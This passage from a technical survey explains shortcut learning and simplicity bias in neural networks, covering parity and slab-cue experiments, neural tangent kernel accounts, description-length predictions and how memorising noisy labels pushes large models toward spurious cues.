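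The bit strings of Qiu and colleagues allow a direct comparison between the effects of complexity and predictivity. Each bit added to a parity cue divides its initial gradient by roughly $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the length of the input, or by about ten for a 100-bit input. Lowering the cue's predictivity from 1 to 0.9 reduces the gradient by only a fifth. A four-bit shortcut that is wrong a tenth of the time therefore gets a far stronger initial gradient than a ten-bit signal that is always right.

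Complex functions are easier to learn if they can be built up in stages. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a function's leap, roughly the largest number of new inputs a network must combine at once to make further progress. A parity of ten bits has leap 10, because no smaller group of bits helps. A function such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 1, because each term adds one bit to those already used. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that for random inputs of dimension $d$, training time grows roughly as $d^{\max(\text{leap},2)}$, and they prove a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks.

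When Qiu and colleagues used staircase functions for both the shortcut and the intended signal, the network learned the two at the same time. Training therefore doesn't always have an early phase in which the network has learned only the shortcut.

### The kernel account

Another way to predict the order is to use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Two messages that both contain "kill" have a high kernel value, because a step that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other. The kernel $K(x,x')$ is the inner product of the output's gradients at $x$ and $x'$, taken with respect to the weights. In the limit of infinite width, and with suitable starting weights, the kernel stays constant during training.

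The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of scores across the data that training fits independently of one another. With the squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between score and label, the unlearned part of pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, so training fits patterns with larger eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ faster.

For a linear filter with only the keyword and one sign, the leading pattern is the sum of the two cues, with eigenvalue 1.48. The other pattern is their difference, with eigenvalue 0.52, so the filter is slower to learn what to do when the cues disagree. If the keyword's values are +10 and −10, the eigenvalues are 100.2 and 0.77, and the leading pattern is almost exactly the keyword, which the filter learns about 130 times as fast as the other pattern.

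Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this account to clustered data. In their model, large clusters contain the examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label, and small clusters contain those on which it disagrees. They prove that in a linear network, directions towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues when the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin.

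Cluster size can still matter after training has converged. If the centres $\mu_k$ are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ under the squared loss has the size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take centres at distance 1 and clusters with 45 and 5 per cent of the data. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. With a variance of 1, they are 0.31 and 0.05, so the larger cluster has more than six times the influence.

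Lim and colleagues also prove that spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores discussed earlier, leads to the same proportions when the penalty is very strong. They conclude that margin maximisation can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. Their conclusion doesn't contradict Puli and colleagues' results on losses that keep margins equal, because those results assume that the intended signal has no noise.

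To test the account on ordinary networks, Lim and colleagues measured a label's availability by how closely the labelling aligns with the leading eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. A larger patch in the corner of digit images made the patch label more available. For a pretrained ResNet-18, the "shortcut label" was more available than the true label on both Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

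The evidence from photographs is weaker than it seems, because the shortcut labels were defined by looking at the network's test predictions. On Waterbirds, the shortcut label is "waterbird" only for waterbirds on a water background, so it differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land. The network's predictions matched the shortcut label about 83 per cent of the time and the true label about 82 per cent. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3 and 95.1 per cent.

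Pretraining could reverse the order. When colour was the shortcut for telling cats from dogs, it was more available than the true label to a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and the network relied on it. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true label was more available, and the network relied more on the animals.

The measure can also fail when there are several shortcuts. Lim and colleagues made the birds in Waterbirds 40 per cent smaller and trained a network from scratch. It first called every bird a landbird, which was right for 78 per cent of the training images. The background had lower availability than the true label throughout and was learned more slowly at first, but the network's later predictions matched the background more closely than the true label. Availability therefore predicted what the network learned early, but not the shortcut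 it later used.

A cue that is learned faster may not have more influence in the end, because moving a cluster's centre away from the origin raises the eigenvalue, and so the speed of learning, but can lower the final weight. The theory also assumes a constant kernel, which requires an infinitely wide network, whereas ordinary networks change their internal features as they train.

### Stages of training in two-layer networks

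*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) analyses how those internal features change in a two-layer network with very small starting weights and infinitely small training steps.

**Alignment.** At first all scores are close to zero, so every example pulls with strength 0.5 and the neurons don't affect one another. Each neuron turns to increase the size of

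$$G(v)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\varphi(v^\top x_i),$$

which measures how well a neuron with direction $v$ predicts the label by itself ($\varphi$ is a very slightly smoothed ReLU). Neurons that reach the directions where $|G|$ is largest grow fastest, and the others remain negligible.

**Growth.** The leading neurons then grow to ordinary size while hardly changing direction. A network of any width behaves like a small one with one neuron for each leading direction.

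For the last stage of training, Tsoy and Konstantinov consider data with an XOR pattern. One class lies near $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the other near $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so no straight line separates them. As training continues, the relative size of everything in the network outside the four leading directions falls to zero. The proof assumes that a four-neuron network converges in a particular way, an assumption they support with simulations. In an experiment with 4,096 neurons, almost all ended up pointing in the four predicted directions.

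These results suggest that features from the middle of training might transfer better to new tasks than those from the end. To test this, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 for 256 epochs on photographs joined to handwritten digits, always pairing each digit with the same class of object. At various points they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its last-layer features to recognise the objects when the digits were random. Accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Even at its peak it was only about 45 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent that the same training recipe reaches on photographs alone.

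The late fall in accuracy occurred only when the simple classifier had a small penalty on its weights. Without the penalty, its weights were about 50 times as large. The network therefore still contained the information about the objects, but at a much smaller scale than the digit features. With ordinary starting weights, the fall was somewhat smaller, at 6.4 points.

The theorems on alignment and growth do not require separable data, but the convergence result requires the network to fit every example, so it does not cover overlapping classes, where conflict examples continue to influence the weights. Tsoy and Konstantinov ran one version of the experiment in which the digit had a 5 per cent chance of not matching the object. The network still favoured the digits, but the late fall in accuracy disappeared.

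## Controlled experiments on simple cues against more reliable ones

A simple cue that is sometimes wrong leaves some training signal for harder cues, so in theory a network with enough data and time should learn those too. Researchers have tested this on data that lets them set separately how often each cue is right and how hard it is to extract. In some experiments, networks never used a perfect cue because a simpler one was right 95 per cent of the time. In others, networks settled on the more reliable cue in every case.

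### A noisy linear cue against perfect slabs

Shah and colleagues built inputs from coordinates that each predict the label. In a linear cue, one class takes values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a slab cue, the classes occupy alternating intervals, or slabs, so five slabs require four thresholds and seven require six. Each input had 50 coordinates, which a random rotation then mixed.

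At first, every cue predicted the label perfectly. Given one linear cue and 49 five-slab cues, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear cue alone. Shuffling that cue reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab cues had no effect. The result was the same with 249 slab cues. When the simplest cue had five slabs and the others had seven, the networks used only the five-slab cue, so the preference for the simplest cue does not depend on it being linear.

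Shah and colleagues found the same result with images. They joined a handwritten 0 to each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 to each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs perfectly using only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, classified the vehicles with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues proved that a network trained on a simplified version of the slab data makes almost no use of the harder cue. The linear coordinate is −1 in one class and 1 in the other. The three-slab coordinate is 0 in one class and −1 or 1 in the other. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are noise. The network has one layer of $k$ ReLU units and is trained on the hinge loss, which is $\max(0,1-m)$ for an example with margin $m$. After a number of steps that doesn't grow with $d$, the network is almost always right on new data. Each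 unit's weight on the linear coordinate is then about $2/\sqrt k$ in size, and its weight on the slab coordinate is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$. According to Shah and colleagues, this holds even when the slab cue separates the classes by a much wider margin.

The slab cue is slow to learn because its values −1 and 1 indicate the same class, so their gradients push a unit's weight in opposite directions and nearly cancel. The remainder is proportional to the share of the unit's weight already on the slab coordinate, typically about $1/\sqrt d$ at the start. The linear coordinate receives the full gradient from every example that activates the unit. Since the hinge loss has no gradient once a margin exceeds 1, training stops soon after the linear cue has raised the margins. The logistic loss always has some gradient, so the theorem does not establish what longer training on that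 loss would do.

In all these tests, the networks lost no accuracy on i.i.d. data by ignoring the harder cues. Shah and colleagues then made the linear cue less reliable. In a tenth of the examples, its value was drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label, which lowered its predictivity to 95 per cent. The other 49 coordinates were perfectly predictive seven-slab cues, and networks trained on those alone reached 100 per cent accuracy on test data. Networks that also received the linear cue scored only 94.0 to 94.9 per cent. Shuffling the slab cues left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.1 to 94.6 per cent, while shuffling the linear cue reduced it to about 50 per cent. The result held for six networks with one or two hidden layers, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay.

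This is surprising, because a network can tell from the linear cue's value when the cue is useless. The cue is always right outside the narrow band around zero, so those examples stop contributing to the gradient once the network has learned it. Under the logistic loss, each example inside the band would still contribute a gradient of about 0.5 with respect to the network's output, leaving a tenth of the original training signal for learning the slabs. But the networks' training accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, and the linear cue accounts for only 95 per cent, so they had fitted between two thirds and nearly all of the examples it gets wrong. Since they had not learned the slabs, they must have memorised accidental details of those examples, which removed the remaining signal for learning the slabs.

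### Whether more data lets the better cue win

If memorisation is the cause, a network that can't memorise should come to rely on the perfect cue. This happened in the bit-string experiments of Qiu and colleagues, where every example was new. Simple shortcuts delayed learning of the perfect cue the most, but even a shortcut almost as complex as that cue delayed it substantially.

That study used different cues and networks from those of Shah and colleagues, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data. Paren varied the amount of data within a single design. Each cue was the parity of half the bits in a string, and the network had to work out which half. Five weak cues were short and right 60 per cent of the time, so a majority vote among them would be right 68 per cent of the time. A sixth cue was always right but could be longer.

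With 8,000 training examples, an MLP and a Transformer both fitted about 99.9 per cent of the training data. Neither learned to use the perfect cue when it had ten or more bits, or 14 or more if the weak cues had only two bits each. With fresh examples at every step, the MLP improved in every setting, which supports the memorisation explanation, at least for MLPs. The Transformer often did worse with fresh examples, probably because it needed more training steps.

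Paren also set two cues against each other. One had eight bits and was right 85 per cent of the time, while the other varied from six to 12 bits in length and from 50 to 100 per cent in accuracy. The less reliable cue was wrong wherever the more reliable one was, so combining them could not improve accuracy. With at least 80,000 training examples, both architectures learned to use the more reliable cue in every case, even when it was the longer one. Extreme simplicity bias is therefore not inevitable when the simple cue errs. However, these networks can still learn 12-bit parities, and 80,000 examples might not be enough for a much harder signal.

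The choice of optimiser also affects the outcome. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, used the digit-and-vehicle images but made the digit indicate the wrong class in 5 per cent of them. A network that recognises the vehicles 95.4 per cent of the time should then weight the two cues about equally and get many conflict examples right. Accuracy in the worst group was 0.8 per cent with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and still only 14.2 per cent with Adam.

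When Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on data without the correlation, worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0 per cent for SGD and 84.7 per cent for Adam. Both networks had therefore already learned useful features of the vehicles, the harder cue, but their final layers had given those features too little weight.

Adam may help because it changes all weights at similar speeds, so a cue with a weak gradient is learned with less delay. Vasudeva and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks on data where the best boundary is bent. Gradient descent led to a straight boundary that used only one coordinate, while a simplified form of Adam, in which every weight takes a step of the same size, led to a bent boundary that used both. The proof replaces the logistic loss with a linear one, under which an example's contribution to the gradient doesn't shrink as the network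 fits it, so the proof does not cover starvation. But the difference also appeared when an ordinary network was trained on bit strings in which a one-bit shortcut was right 90 per cent of the time and an eight-bit signal was always right. At comparable training loss, test accuracy was 89.6 per cent with SGD and 97.9 per cent with Adam.

### Predictivity against availability

The slab experiments make a cue harder by bending its decision boundary. Hermann and colleagues instead kept both cues linear and varied how large each one appears in the input. Every example has a value $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the intended signal. Each value follows a bell curve centred on $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, and a larger $\mu$ makes the cue more predictive. The input is a list of 100 numbers,

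$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c ,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set the size of each cue.

After training, Hermann and colleagues test the network on an even grid of values of $z_s$ and $z_c$. Let $A_s$ be the share of grid points at which the decision agrees with the sign of $z_s$, and $A_c$ the share at which it agrees with the sign of $z_c$. Their measure of reliance on the shortcut then amounts to

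$$|2A_s-1|-|2A_c-1| ,$$

which is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the intended signal. Shortcut bias is again the excess over the optimal classifier's score.

In a typical setting, the intended signal is right 90 per cent of the time, the shortcut is right 85 per cent of the time, and their values have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The optimal classifier gives the intended signal about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut, for a reliance score of −0.67. It is right 90.7 per cent of the time, so the shortcut adds less than one percentage point of accuracy. One trained network had a shortcut bias of 0.53, which in this setting would raise the reliance score to −0.14, or nearly equal reliance on both cues.

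Linear models stayed close to the optimum however large the shortcut was. This fits the earlier result that the scale of a cue makes no difference at the optimum when classes overlap. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, and deeper networks were more biased. When both cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive.

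Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and nonlinear models with the neural tangent kernel. In their approximation, a linear network is equally sensitive to both cues whatever their size, but a two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever

$$\alpha_s\mu_s>\alpha_c\mu_c .$$

The value of $\mu$ is 1.28 for a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time, 1.04 at 85 per cent and 0.25 at 60 per cent. If the intended signal is right 90 per cent of the time, a shortcut that is right 85 per cent of the time would have to be only 1.24 times as large to dominate, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time would have to be about five times as large. These thresholds are probably not accurate for real networks, because the derivation assumes infinite width and replaces the kernel with a simpler function. The first difference between the cues also appears only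 in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the derivation gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. In their experiments on depth and activation functions, Hermann and colleagues made the shortcut 32 or 64 times as large as the intended signal.

The finding that depth increases bias seems to conflict with *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), which found that models with more capacity were more robust at any given level of task difficulty. The results probably differ because the intended signal was harder to learn in the 2023 experiments. It had a complicated boundary, and models of a fixed size relied more on the shortcut as that boundary became more complex. Extra capacity can help a network learn such a boundary. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, a linear model could already use the intended signal, so additional layers added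 only their own inductive bias.

To test availability in images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less predictive cue. This could help explain why backgrounds are such common shortcuts, since they usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern on bird photographs. They kept the species predicting the label 99 per cent of the time and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy rose on photographs where the two agreed and fell on those where they conflicted, and the gap grew much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. The network did better on the conflicting photographs when the birds were larger, or when the researchers removed patches of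 the background or its colour. In photographs of celebrities, networks meant to judge attractiveness relied too much on whether the person was smiling.

The optimal classifier in these comparisons is given the exact species, whereas a network has to recognise it from pixels. The network's recognition mistakes act like extra error in the species cue, so its excess reliance on the background reflects both the difficulty of recognising birds and any further preference for backgrounds.

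### When a complex cue is worth its cost

Marty and colleagues predict from the size of the training set which cue a network will use. They treat learning as compression. Suppose someone already has the inputs and needs the labels. One can send a model $p$ that predicts the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. The total cost in bits is

$$J(p)=L(p)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\log_2 p(y_n\mid x_n),$$

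where $L(p)$ is the description length of the model. A complex cue costs more to describe, but each additional example repays some of that cost if the cue predicts the labels better. The complex cue becomes the cheaper choice once

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}}-\ell_{\text{complex}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the average cost per label. If the complex cue takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, it pays off after 20,000 examples.

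For the threat filter, the formula shows how cue errors and label errors affect how much data is needed. Suppose the intended signal always gives the true label but takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the keyword. The table assumes label errors are random.

| Keyword and labels | Bits saved per example by the intended signal | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword wrong in 10% of messages, labels correct | 0.47 | 4,300 |
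| Keyword wrong in 1% of messages, labels correct | 0.08 | 25,000 |
| Keyword wrong in 10% of messages, 10% of labels wrong | 0.21 | 9,500 |
| Keyword never wrong, 10% of labels wrong | 0 | No amount is enough |

Label noise more than doubles the amount of data needed when the keyword is wrong in a tenth of messages. The noise makes both cues worse at predicting the recorded labels, but it affects the intended signal more, because that signal would otherwise predict every label correctly. In the last row, the two cues predict the recorded labels equally well, so the simpler one is favored regardless of the amount of data.

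Marty and colleagues estimate the description length of a cue by training networks on data in which only that cue is informative. They start with a few examples, add more, and count the extra bits needed to encode each new batch of labels before the network has fully learned the cue. A cue is simple by this measure if the network learns it from few examples.

They tested the formula on handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the digit's colour matched the label in 75 per cent of images. Small MLPs relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large, and they switched at about the size the formula predicted. When colour was less predictive, they switched at a smaller training set size. Across all settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

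The formula predicts an abrupt switch because it compares models that each use a different cue, but the networks changed gradually and used both cues for a while. Its success is also partly guaranteed, because the description lengths come from the learning curves of the same kind of network. The experiment still shows that one can predict which of two competing cues a network will use from how quickly it learns each one alone.

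More data can also make a classifier less robust. In another version of the task, 15 per cent of the labels were wrong, so shape predicted the recorded label only 85 per cent of the time. Colour again depended on the recorded label, but the relationship was reversed in half of the images, so colour alone did not predict the label. The watermark patterns described earlier indicated whether the relationship was reversed. There were 50 patterns for each case, and a network that memorised all 100 could combine them with colour to predict every recorded label, including the wrong ones.

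As the training set grew, the networks first learned to use shape and then switched to colour and the patterns, so they relied on shape most at an intermediate amount of data. Using more patterns delayed this switch because they took longer to memorise. With correct labels, shape would have predicted everything and the patterns would have saved no bits. The harm from more data therefore depended on the label errors and on a cue that could predict them. Something similar might happen to a threat filter if one careless annotator had labelled all the messages from a particular forum. With enough data, the filter could learn to recognise the forum and reproduce the annotator's mistakes.

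### Errors in the input

In some data the labels are right but the input is corrupted, for example by typing errors. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, trained networks on bit strings in which each bit had some chance of being flipped, then tested whether the networks had learned the rule that produced the labels from the original bits.

Input errors can make the true rule a poor choice for the training data. Suppose a message is a threat only if three signs are all present, each sign is present half the time, and each is recorded wrongly a quarter of the time. When all three are recorded as present, they really are all present only 42 per cent of the time ($0.75^3 \approx 0.42$). The best prediction is therefore always "harmless", which is right 87.5 per cent of the time. The true rule, which would be perfect on clean inputs, is right only 85.5 per cent of the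 time on the corrupted ones.

Peters and colleagues tested Transformers on 3,200 random rules that depended on five to eight bits. The networks came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted data but usually failed on clean data. The best rule for the corrupted data was never more sensitive to changes in the input than the true rule, and was usually much less sensitive. This doesn't by itself show a simplicity bias, because any learner that minimised its errors would have learned the same rule.

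They therefore constructed a rule with a much less sensitive alternative that was almost exactly as accurate on the corrupted data. Transformers converged to the alternative. Penalising low sensitivity in the loss led the transformers to the true rule, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. This is good evidence that simplicity bias can decide between rules that fit about equally well. When the simpler rule was much more accurate on the corrupted data, the penalty did not help.

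LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture with less preference for simple functions, also failed to find the constructed rule, because they memorised the training data. Simplicity bias helped on sparse majority votes over an odd number of bits, where the true rule is also the best one for corrupted inputs. In those tests, the median Transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the failures require high rates of input error, which may not occur in natural data.

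### Architecture and training budget

The comparison between Paren's Transformers and the MLPs depends heavily on the number of training steps. The table gives a Transformer's accuracy on an 18-bit parity that always gave the correct label. One set of runs used 10,000 training steps regardless of the amount of data. In the other, the number of steps grew with the size of the training set, so the network saw each example about 320 times.

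| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, steps in proportion to data | Test accuracy, steps in proportion to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

The Transformer memorised the training set when trained on 2,400 examples for 10,000 steps. With 80,000 examples, it had not begun to fit the data after 10,000 steps but reached perfect accuracy after 100,000. At 8,000 examples, both schedules ran for 10,000 steps, so the differences in that row are due to chance.

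An experiment that adds data without adding steps could therefore make a Transformer look more dependent on a simple cue when it has simply had too few steps to learn the harder one. This probably explains why the Transformer in the six-cue test often did worse on fresh examples, even after 100,000 steps of training. The MLP did not have this problem. With roughly ten times as much data and the same 10,000 steps, the longest parity it reliably learned rose from 16 to 22 bits.

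Which architecture does better also depends on the amount of data. Paren trained MLPs and Transformers on five cues. Longer cues were more reliable, and each cue was wrong wherever a more reliable one was wrong. With 8,000 examples, the smallest Transformer reached almost 78 per cent accuracy, far above the best MLP, because nearly all the MLPs had memorised the training set. With more data, the MLPs overtook the Transformers.

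Convolutional networks and vision Transformers both rely on a shortcut if it is predictive enough. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task with four shapes and four textures, in which shape was the correct answer. A small convolutional network scored 89.4 per cent when the texture matched the shape as in training, but 5.6 per cent when the two conflicted. A small vision Transformer scored 100 per cent and 3.8 per cent respectively.

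Reliance on texture also depended on how predictive it was early in training. Training the convolutional network first on images with random textures raised its accuracy on conflict examples to 81.2 per cent and lowered its accuracy on matching images by less than two points. Degrading the early images without making the texture less predictive helped less.

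## When a large network memorises noisy labels

The log-odds weights describe a model that cannot fit its mislabelled examples. A large network usually can fit them, by using accidental details such as a typing error or an unusual word. Researchers call this interpolation. The training sample is then separable even though the classes overlap in the population, so the maximum-margin theory applies again.

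### Why a sample becomes separable

For a linear model, this is a matter of counting equations. Put the $n$ training examples in the rows of a matrix $X$, with one column per cue. If the rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many cues as examples, the equation $Xw=y$ has a solution for any list of labels $y$. Wu and colleagues write one down explicitly:

$$w=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y .$$

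Every margin is then exactly 1, even if the labels came from coin tosses.

Fewer cues than examples can be enough to separate the data, because each score only needs the right sign. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, cite a result by Cover for labels that are independent of the inputs. As the data grow, a sample becomes almost certain to be separable if it has more than half as many cues as examples, and almost certain not to be if it has fewer than half.

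Candès and Sur extended the result to labels that depend on normally distributed inputs, and found that stronger dependence lowers the threshold. Their formula also covers a keyword that is right 90 per cent of the time, combined with irrelevant, normally distributed details. The threshold then falls from 0.5 to 0.255, so 10,000 messages become separable with about 2,550 irrelevant details. Fewer details are needed because the keyword already classifies nine messages in ten correctly. The threshold is the same whether the remaining tenth are cue errors or wrong labels. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) shows that a strong signal and many dimensions can together make a sample separable when neither would alone.

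### Memorising the exceptions

Many classifiers can fit the same separable sample, but they have to memorise different examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proposed in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that large models favour solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A model that follows the shortcut has to memorise only the conflict examples, whereas one that follows the intended signal has to memorise every example on which that signal is too noisy to give the right answer, and there may be many more of those.

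They proved a version of this for a linear model whose inputs contain the intended signal, a shortcut and many irrelevant noise coordinates. As in the data of Puli and colleagues, the model can memorise an example using that example's own noise. Memorising makes the weight vector longer, so the maximum-margin solution tends to memorise little. If the shortcut is much less noisy than the intended signal and fewer than one in 2,001 examples are conflict examples, this solution misclassifies at least two thirds of new examples from its worst group. A model without the noise coordinates, trained with equal total weight on each group, can misclassify less than a quarter of its worst group.

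Sagawa and colleagues also varied the size of models trained on two sets of photographs and one artificial data set. The table shows worst-group error on test data.

| Data | Best small model | Large models that fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut) | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds (bird type, with background as the shortcut) | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
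| Artificial data | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average error fell as the models grew. The loss used to train all these models gave each group the same total weight. Without this reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so the experiments show that small models relied on reweighting to avoid shortcuts and that large models lost its benefit.

Further tests support the memorisation account. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut in the artificial data with noise, or made the groups equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4 per cent of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent. The maximum-margin theory explains why discarding examples worked better than reweighting them. Reweighting leaves the margin constraints unchanged, while discarding most of the majority removes many of the examples that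 a model using the intended signal would have to memorise.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the role of memorisation by training a model on the same task with and without example-specific noise. The shortcut was right 90 per cent of the time and five times as large as the intended signal. The model learned the shortcut first in both versions. Without the noise, it could fit the examples where the shortcut was wrong only by using the intended signal, and it then did well on new examples of that kind. When the noise was present, the model memorised those examples and kept relying on the shortcut, much as in the linear experiment of Puli and colleagues.

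Networks trained on photographs show signs of the same process. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction for each Waterbirds photograph depended on having trained on that photograph, and found more dependence in the minority groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) identified memorised examples by checking which predictions flipped under perturbation. Using these examples to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent using the true groups. The flips must therefore have identified many of the conflict examples.

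### When the intended signal is perfect

Sagawa and colleagues' argument depends on the intended signal being noisier than the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that a maximum-margin classifier can use a shortcut even when the intended signal separates the classes perfectly. Using a high-dimensional representation of handwritten digits, they found that the norm of the weights needed to separate the classes grew as they added examples, perhaps because larger samples contain more unusual digits.

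Let $r$ be the length of the shortest weight vector that separates the conflict examples using only the intended signal, divided by the length needed for the whole training set. Because there are few conflict examples, $r$ is small. It can then take less weight to use the shortcut for the majority and the intended signal mainly for the conflict examples. For a shortcut with values +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight satisfies

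$$1-2\sqrt r\;\le\; w_{\text{shortcut}}\;\le\;\frac1r-1 .$$

If $r=0.01$, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut lowers a margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. If $r=0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11. They call this imbalance geometric skew. Unlike the statistical skew discussed earlier, it does not go away with longer training.

### Memorisation acts like a penalty

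The amount of data also matters. Take the earlier pair of cues, a perfect intended signal with values ±1 and a shortcut with values ±10 that is right 90 per cent of the time, and let the shortcut be the keyword. Each message now also has a noise vector of squared length $s$, perpendicular to all the others. Raising one message's margin by $c$ through its noise adds $c^2/s$ to the squared length of the weights. The maximum-margin solution therefore minimises

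$$\|w\|^2+\frac1s\sum_n \max(0,\,1-m_n)^2 ,$$

where $w$ now contains only the weights of the two real cues and $m_n$ is the margin they give to message $n$.

This is the same kind of problem as fitting non-separable data with a penalty on the weights. The first term favours cues with a large scale, and the second favours cues that are rarely wrong. With $s=1{,}000$ and 1,000 messages, the keyword contributes ±0.58 to the score and the intended signal ±0.27, so the model follows the keyword on new conflict examples. With 10,000 messages, the keyword contributes ±0.17 and the intended signal ±0.78, so the model follows the intended signal. An interpolating model still weights cues by how often they are wrong, but it is also biased towards cues with a large scale, and this bias shrinks as the data grow.

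*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a related result for nonlinear models. Each label is a number that depends on a core part of the input plus random noise, and the input also has a spurious part that is correlated with the core. To measure reliance on the spurious part, Bombari and Mondelli take it from one input, combine it with an unrelated core part, and check whether the model's output still varies with the original label. When there are more examples than input dimensions, linear regression without a penalty shows no reliance on average, despite the label noise. Adding a penalty creates reliance, which is still increasing with the penalty at the strength that gives the best predictions on i.i.d. data.

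They then pass the inputs through a very wide layer of random nonlinear units and train only the output weights. Even without an explicit penalty, the predictions match those of linear regression with a penalty of strength

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2},$$

where $2d$ is the number of input dimensions, $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation function and $\tilde\mu$ the nonlinear part. A tanh activation gave a penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious part. A more nearly linear activation gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance. Width does not appear in the formula, so once the layer is wide enough, making it wider should have little effect, while more data should reduce the reliance. The proof does not cover networks that learn their internal features, but a trained two-layer network also relied on the spurious part when it had almost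 no penalty.

### What wrong labels add

With random label noise, even a model that uses only a perfect intended signal has to memorise some examples, which reduces its advantage over a model that uses only the shortcut. The table shows how many of 1,000 messages each model would memorise if the keyword matched the true label 90 per cent of the time.

| Labels flipped at random | Memorised with the intended signal | Memorised with the keyword | Difference |
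|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 25% | 250 | 300 | 50 |

In general, the shortcut classifier has to memorise $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more examples than the classifier that uses the intended signal, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\gamma$ is the keyword's predictivity and $\eta$ is the share of flipped labels. In Qiao and Low's theorem, each memorised example adds a constant amount to the squared length of the weight vector. The shortcut classifier has the shorter weight vector if using the shortcut instead of the intended signal reduces the squared length by more than the extra memorised examples increase it. Label noise makes this condition easier to meet, and more data makes it harder.

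But the theorem compares two extreme classifiers, and training can combine the cues. In the two-cue example above, random flips multiply both contributions by $1-2\eta$, so the model's relative reliance on the keyword doesn't change. With 10,000 messages and 10 per cent noise, the score falls from 0.61 to 0.49 for a new conflict example and from 0.96 to 0.77 for a new message on which the cues agree. Real noise vectors are never exactly perpendicular, so memorising also adds random errors to the scores of new messages. These errors are most likely to flip the predictions for conflict examples, which have the smallest scores.

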